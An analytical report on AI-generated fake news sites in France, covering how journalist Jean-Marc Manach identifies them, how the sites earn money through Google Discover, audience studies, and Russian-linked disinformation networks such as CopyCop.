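Jean-Marc Manach wrote most of what Next has published about AI-generated news. Articles by Saliou on the subject are hard to find. The closest is probably her interview with Le Ludec, which is about data workers rather than news, though she may have written others. According to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), which Next's newsroom co-wrote with the association Wikimédia France, Next has devoted about sixty articles to AI-generated news sites. Manach had written about fifty articles on the issue by July.

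### How Manach identifies a site

In early 2024, Google Alerts began sending Manach to news sites he had never heard of, and he found that their journalists didn't exist. According to *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), Manach mostly investigates who is behind a site. He doesn't use automatic AI detectors because they too often wrongly flag human writing and miss machine writing.

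He checks whether the authors exist anywhere else, how many articles they publish and at what hours. He reads the legal notice to find the publisher, then looks up the owner in WHOIS, the public register of domain names, to see what else they own. He also searches for other sites with the same advertising ID. The ID identifies the account that receives the advertising money, so sites that share one probably have the same owner. The text matters less, though heavy formatting and a list of frequently asked questions add to his suspicion, and no single clue is decisive.

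This method should work best on people who own many sites, because someone who runs one AI-written site under their own name and publishes at a believable pace leaves far fewer traces.

Next counts only sites that publish mostly AI-generated articles without proper human checks. It leaves out sites where journalists use AI for headlines, summaries or translations, and even those where some journalists "cheat" with it, according to *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA*, an article by Acrimed, which campaigns against the concentration of media ownership.

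Wikipedia volunteers have provided the best check on the list so far. In 2025, Next gave them just over 800 sites that it had identified as AI-generated and that Wikipedia articles cited. The volunteers found no false positives, Truong writes. If those sites were a random sample, the true error rate would very likely be below 0.4%, or fewer than 80 sites in 20,000. But they weren't a random sample, and Next has added most of its list since then. Manach keeps the full list secret so that operators are easier to track, which also makes the list harder for outsiders to test.

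### How much of the rise is new sites?

Manach's count has risen from about 75 to nearly 20,000 in two and a half years. The July 2025 total comes from *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025), and the December 2025 total comes from *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l’IA* (GESTE, 2025), a press release from a French group of online publishers. The monthly averages below are rough because most of the totals are round numbers.

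| Date | Sites found | Average added per month since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 75 | | Jordaan |
| September 2024 | over 250 | 45 | Jordaan |
| December 2024 | over 500 | 80 | Jordaan |
| February 2025 | 1,000 | 250 | Jordaan |
| July 2025 | over 4,000 | 600 | Waugh |
| December 2025 | over 8,800 | 900 | GESTE |
| July 2026 | over 15,000 | 900 | Jordaan |
| November 2026 | nearly 20,000 | 1,200 | Truong |

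These totals don't separate new sites from older ones that Manach found late, but some of the growth is surely real. In 2023 and 2024, early operators sold YouTube tutorials on how to use generative AI to "hack" Google Discover, a personalised feed of recommended articles. Some operators have since said they are moving into other countries because the French market is overcrowded.

But better detection must explain a lot of it too. Once Manach identifies an operator, he can find their other sites. He told Jordaan that fewer than 300 operators had launched more than 75% of the sites, an average of at least 37 each. About 100 of them run more than 20 sites, and he mentions networks of more than 10,000 sites. If a network that size were entirely on his list of 15,000, finding its operator would have accounted for two-thirds of the list.

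Readers also help by reporting sites through Next's free browser extension, which warns them when they open a site already on the list. The extension has brought in more than 5,000 reports. Even if each had correctly named a different new site, they would explain only about a quarter of the rise in listed sites since February 2025, though one good report can lead to a whole network of sites.

Operators often move to new addresses after being exposed, so the list may also count the same business more than once. Domain registration dates would give a better idea of the true growth rate, except for former news sites that dismissed their journalists and switched to AI. Until someone checks those dates, the count can't reliably show how fast the sites are multiplying, though it is good evidence that there are many of them.

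### How the sites make money

The first step is to get articles cheaply. Some sites translate articles from outlets such as Politico or Euronews. Others use AI to paraphrase the work of French journalists, so that search engines won't treat the copy as a duplicate. The most prolific site in Next's early investigation copied between five and fifteen articles a minute, and up to 6,000 a day. More than 40 French media companies took legal action against a site that was copying at about that rate.

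Other articles are false. According to Waugh, Manach found stories on Google Discover claiming that France would abolish banknotes in October 2025, that grandparents could no longer give money to their grandchildren, and that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine. Another described a giant dodo-like predator under the Antarctic ice. Some operators invent stories deliberately, but in other cases the AI generates false claims and nobody checks them.

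The operator then needs readers. Appearing on Google Discover can bring in a huge number of them in a day, and frightening headlines get more clicks. Manach has seen 500 articles published under a single byline in one day, including several versions of the same story. The aim is to make it more likely that Discover or Microsoft's MSN portal will recommend one.

The site then earns money from advertising, often through Google's own service, AdSense, so Google may both send the readers and supply the advertisements. Manach says two operators earned more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site. He thinks Google's algorithm wrongly treated the time people spent examining a deceptive article and writing complaints about it as a sign of interest in its content.

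Operators can also sell links. Search engines treat a link from another site as a sign that a page is worth reading, so a company may pay for links from dozens of apparently independent news sites to improve its ranking. Some operators now sell the same service to companies that want chatbots to mention them. A site built for this purpose hardly needs human readers, so the number of sites is a bad measure of how many people see them.

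Established media groups are also involved. Manach says that on some sites owned by one of France's three main internet media groups, half of the journalists were invented by AI. Acrimed reports that the regional newspaper group Ouest-France hosted an AI-generated site whose articles also appeared in the newspaper's environment section.

### Who visits them

GESTE, Next and the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie have published two studies of the sites' readers. The first used Médiamétrie's panel of nearly 20,000 people aged two and over. In October 2025, 251 sites from Next's list together had 15.7 million visitors, about a quarter of the French population. All 251 had appeared among the 1,000 sites that Discover recommended most.

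The second study covered 232 sites, including some that MSN recommended. The sites had 23 million visitors in April 2026, nearly 40% of the population, according to GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). Truong's article describes the change as a 60% rise in six months, a figure that comes from the rounded population shares of 25% and 40%. The visitor numbers give a rise of 46%.

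Even 46% is misleading, because the two studies measured different sites. Journal du Net's *Près de 4 français sur 10 consultent des sites d'information* (2026) gives an earlier figure for the 232 sites in the second study, which already had 21.9 million visitors in April 2025. Their monthly audience therefore grew by only 5% in a year, and most of the apparent surge probably comes from a better choice of sites. The audience may also have dipped during 2025 and then recovered, but either way the sites already reached over a third of the country when Next had only just begun to publish its findings.

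With a panel this large, sampling error should be under one percentage point, so the choice of sites matters much more. The first study also used a broad definition, covering sites that use generative AI to write all or part of their content. Neither GESTE nor Next is neutral, since GESTE's members compete with these sites for readers and advertising, and Next compiled the list.

Acrimed quotes Next as saying that one publisher alone reaches 15.7 million people a month. The first study gave exactly the same figure for all 251 sites together. This may be a coincidence, but a mix-up seems at least as likely.

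These audience figures don't show that readers were deceived. Médiamétrie counts someone as a visitor even if they open one article by accident and close it. About 3.5 million people visited the sites on a typical day in April 2026, which means the average monthly visitor came on fewer than five days. Visitors spent less time on each page than they do on traditional news sites and opened a third as many pages. In the first study, 84% of them also read an ordinary news site every day. Many of the articles are also copies of accurate reporting, which mainly harm the journalists whose work was taken. To measure deception, researchers would need to ask visitors whether they believed specific false claims, such as that France was abolishing banknotes.

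The sites can do harm even with low engagement. Someone can take in a false headline on Discover without clicking, so visit counts miss them. Most visitors are over 50, and people that age have good reason to worry about a story that the state plans to take their savings. False stories also reach people who never visit the sites. For example, human journalists repeated a false claim that cars over ten years old would soon need an annual inspection.

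Readers can also reach AI-generated sites through Wikipedia. Its volunteers have found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the sites on Next's list, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a summary from a French research-information service. That is about one in nine of the listed sites. During December 2026, volunteers are working through 31 of the sites in 31 days, and Wikimédia France and Next also plan to stop editors from adding new references to listed sites. Some of the existing references may be sound, such as those an editor added when a site was still a real newspaper, before its owners replaced the staff with AI.

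### What Google and the operators can answer

Google told Waugh in July 2025 that its systems keep the "vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover and keep Search 99% free of spam. Manach says that almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites Discover recommended most that summer were AI-generated. These claims could both be true, because if Google blocks nearly all of an enormous amount of spam, the rest may still make up a fifth of the most recommended sites. Manach's figure is more useful because readers only see what gets through. In the second audience study, Google still supplied more than 60% of the sites' traffic in April 2026, ahead of Meta with 17%.

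Google's policy forbids content made mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether a person or a machine wrote it, but it doesn't forbid AI writing itself. Operators can therefore reasonably argue that using AI to write is legal and that a human editor can supervise the result. Next accepts the principle, since its definition excludes sites where AI only assists journalists.

The AI Act partly accepts it too. Publishers must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

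The defence is weak for the most productive sites. An editor working an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each of 500 articles, too little to check the facts. Some operators don't claim to try. Acrimed found a site covering Digne-les-Bains, an Alpine town of 18,000 people. The operator admits in the site's legal notice that a program writes the articles, that nobody reviews them before publication, and that the photographs don't show the events. Manach said in July that none of the sites on his list were open about their use of AI. The Digne site does disclose its use, but few readers open a legal notice.

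An outsider often can't tell whether anyone checks the articles on a site that publishes at a human pace. The operator could make this clear by naming a real editor and keeping a record of corrections.

### Political disinformation

Most of the sites Manach tracks exist to make money. A much smaller number belong to influence operations, whose organisers want to change what people believe and can afford to lose money. Reporters Without Borders has linked fake French local news sites to Russian propaganda, and the security company Recorded Future has described a similar network, CopyCop, in more detail.

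CopyCop created at least 141 fake French news outlets between February and June 2025, according to *La désinformation assistée par IA ?* (Deschamps, 2026), an article on a blog about information monitoring. The network runs versions of Meta's Llama 3 model without the usual safeguards, on its own machines, to rewrite real press articles, so that each site has a stock of plausible news until the organisers need it for an attack. Manach's list had over 4,000 entries that July, so the 141 outlets would have made up less than 4% of it even if all of them had been included.

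On 4 February 2026, a fake version of the France-Soir website published an article accusing President Emmanuel Macron of links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The article falsely named a real Le Parisien journalist as its author. Viginum, the French state agency that detects foreign digital interference, attributed the operation with very high confidence to the Russian group Storm-1516, with support from CopyCop. The story got about 1.1 million views on X, where accounts that were very probably paid spread it.

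A commercial site and a CopyCop site can look the same to a visitor because both fill their pages with rewritten news. They differ more in how they find an audience, since the commercial operator depends on Google Discover's recommendations, while Storm-1516 paid for attention on a social network. Blocking a site from Discover would therefore hurt the commercial operator badly but have very little effect on Storm-1516.

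The 1.1 million views are also weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because one person can account for several views and paid accounts can inflate the total. In August, RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) reported that very few internet users had directly seen pro-Russian fakes about the politicians Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal. Many more people heard about them from news coverage of the interference. Journalists therefore face a dilemma, because exposing a fake may give it most of its audience.

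Viginum responds mainly by investigating and publishing its findings. In June, it reported on fake sites and misleading accusations against three La France insoumise candidates in that year's municipal elections (franceinfo, *Faux sites, accusations trompeuses contre des candidats*, 2026). The party had spent weeks asking for the report, which came out after the vote. According to Paquette's *Ingérences étrangères* (2026), the government then decided to give the agency more resources before the 2027 presidential election.

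Viginum's remit covers only foreign interference, which excludes French political groups and a French marketing specialist who invents a story about banknotes, although Acrimed reports that the far right controls some of the automated local news sites. The regulator Arcom can also do little under the Digital Services Act, because a false story is often legal. The Act's rules on systemic risk could in principle apply to the way Google recommends such stories, but that would be a matter for the European Commission.
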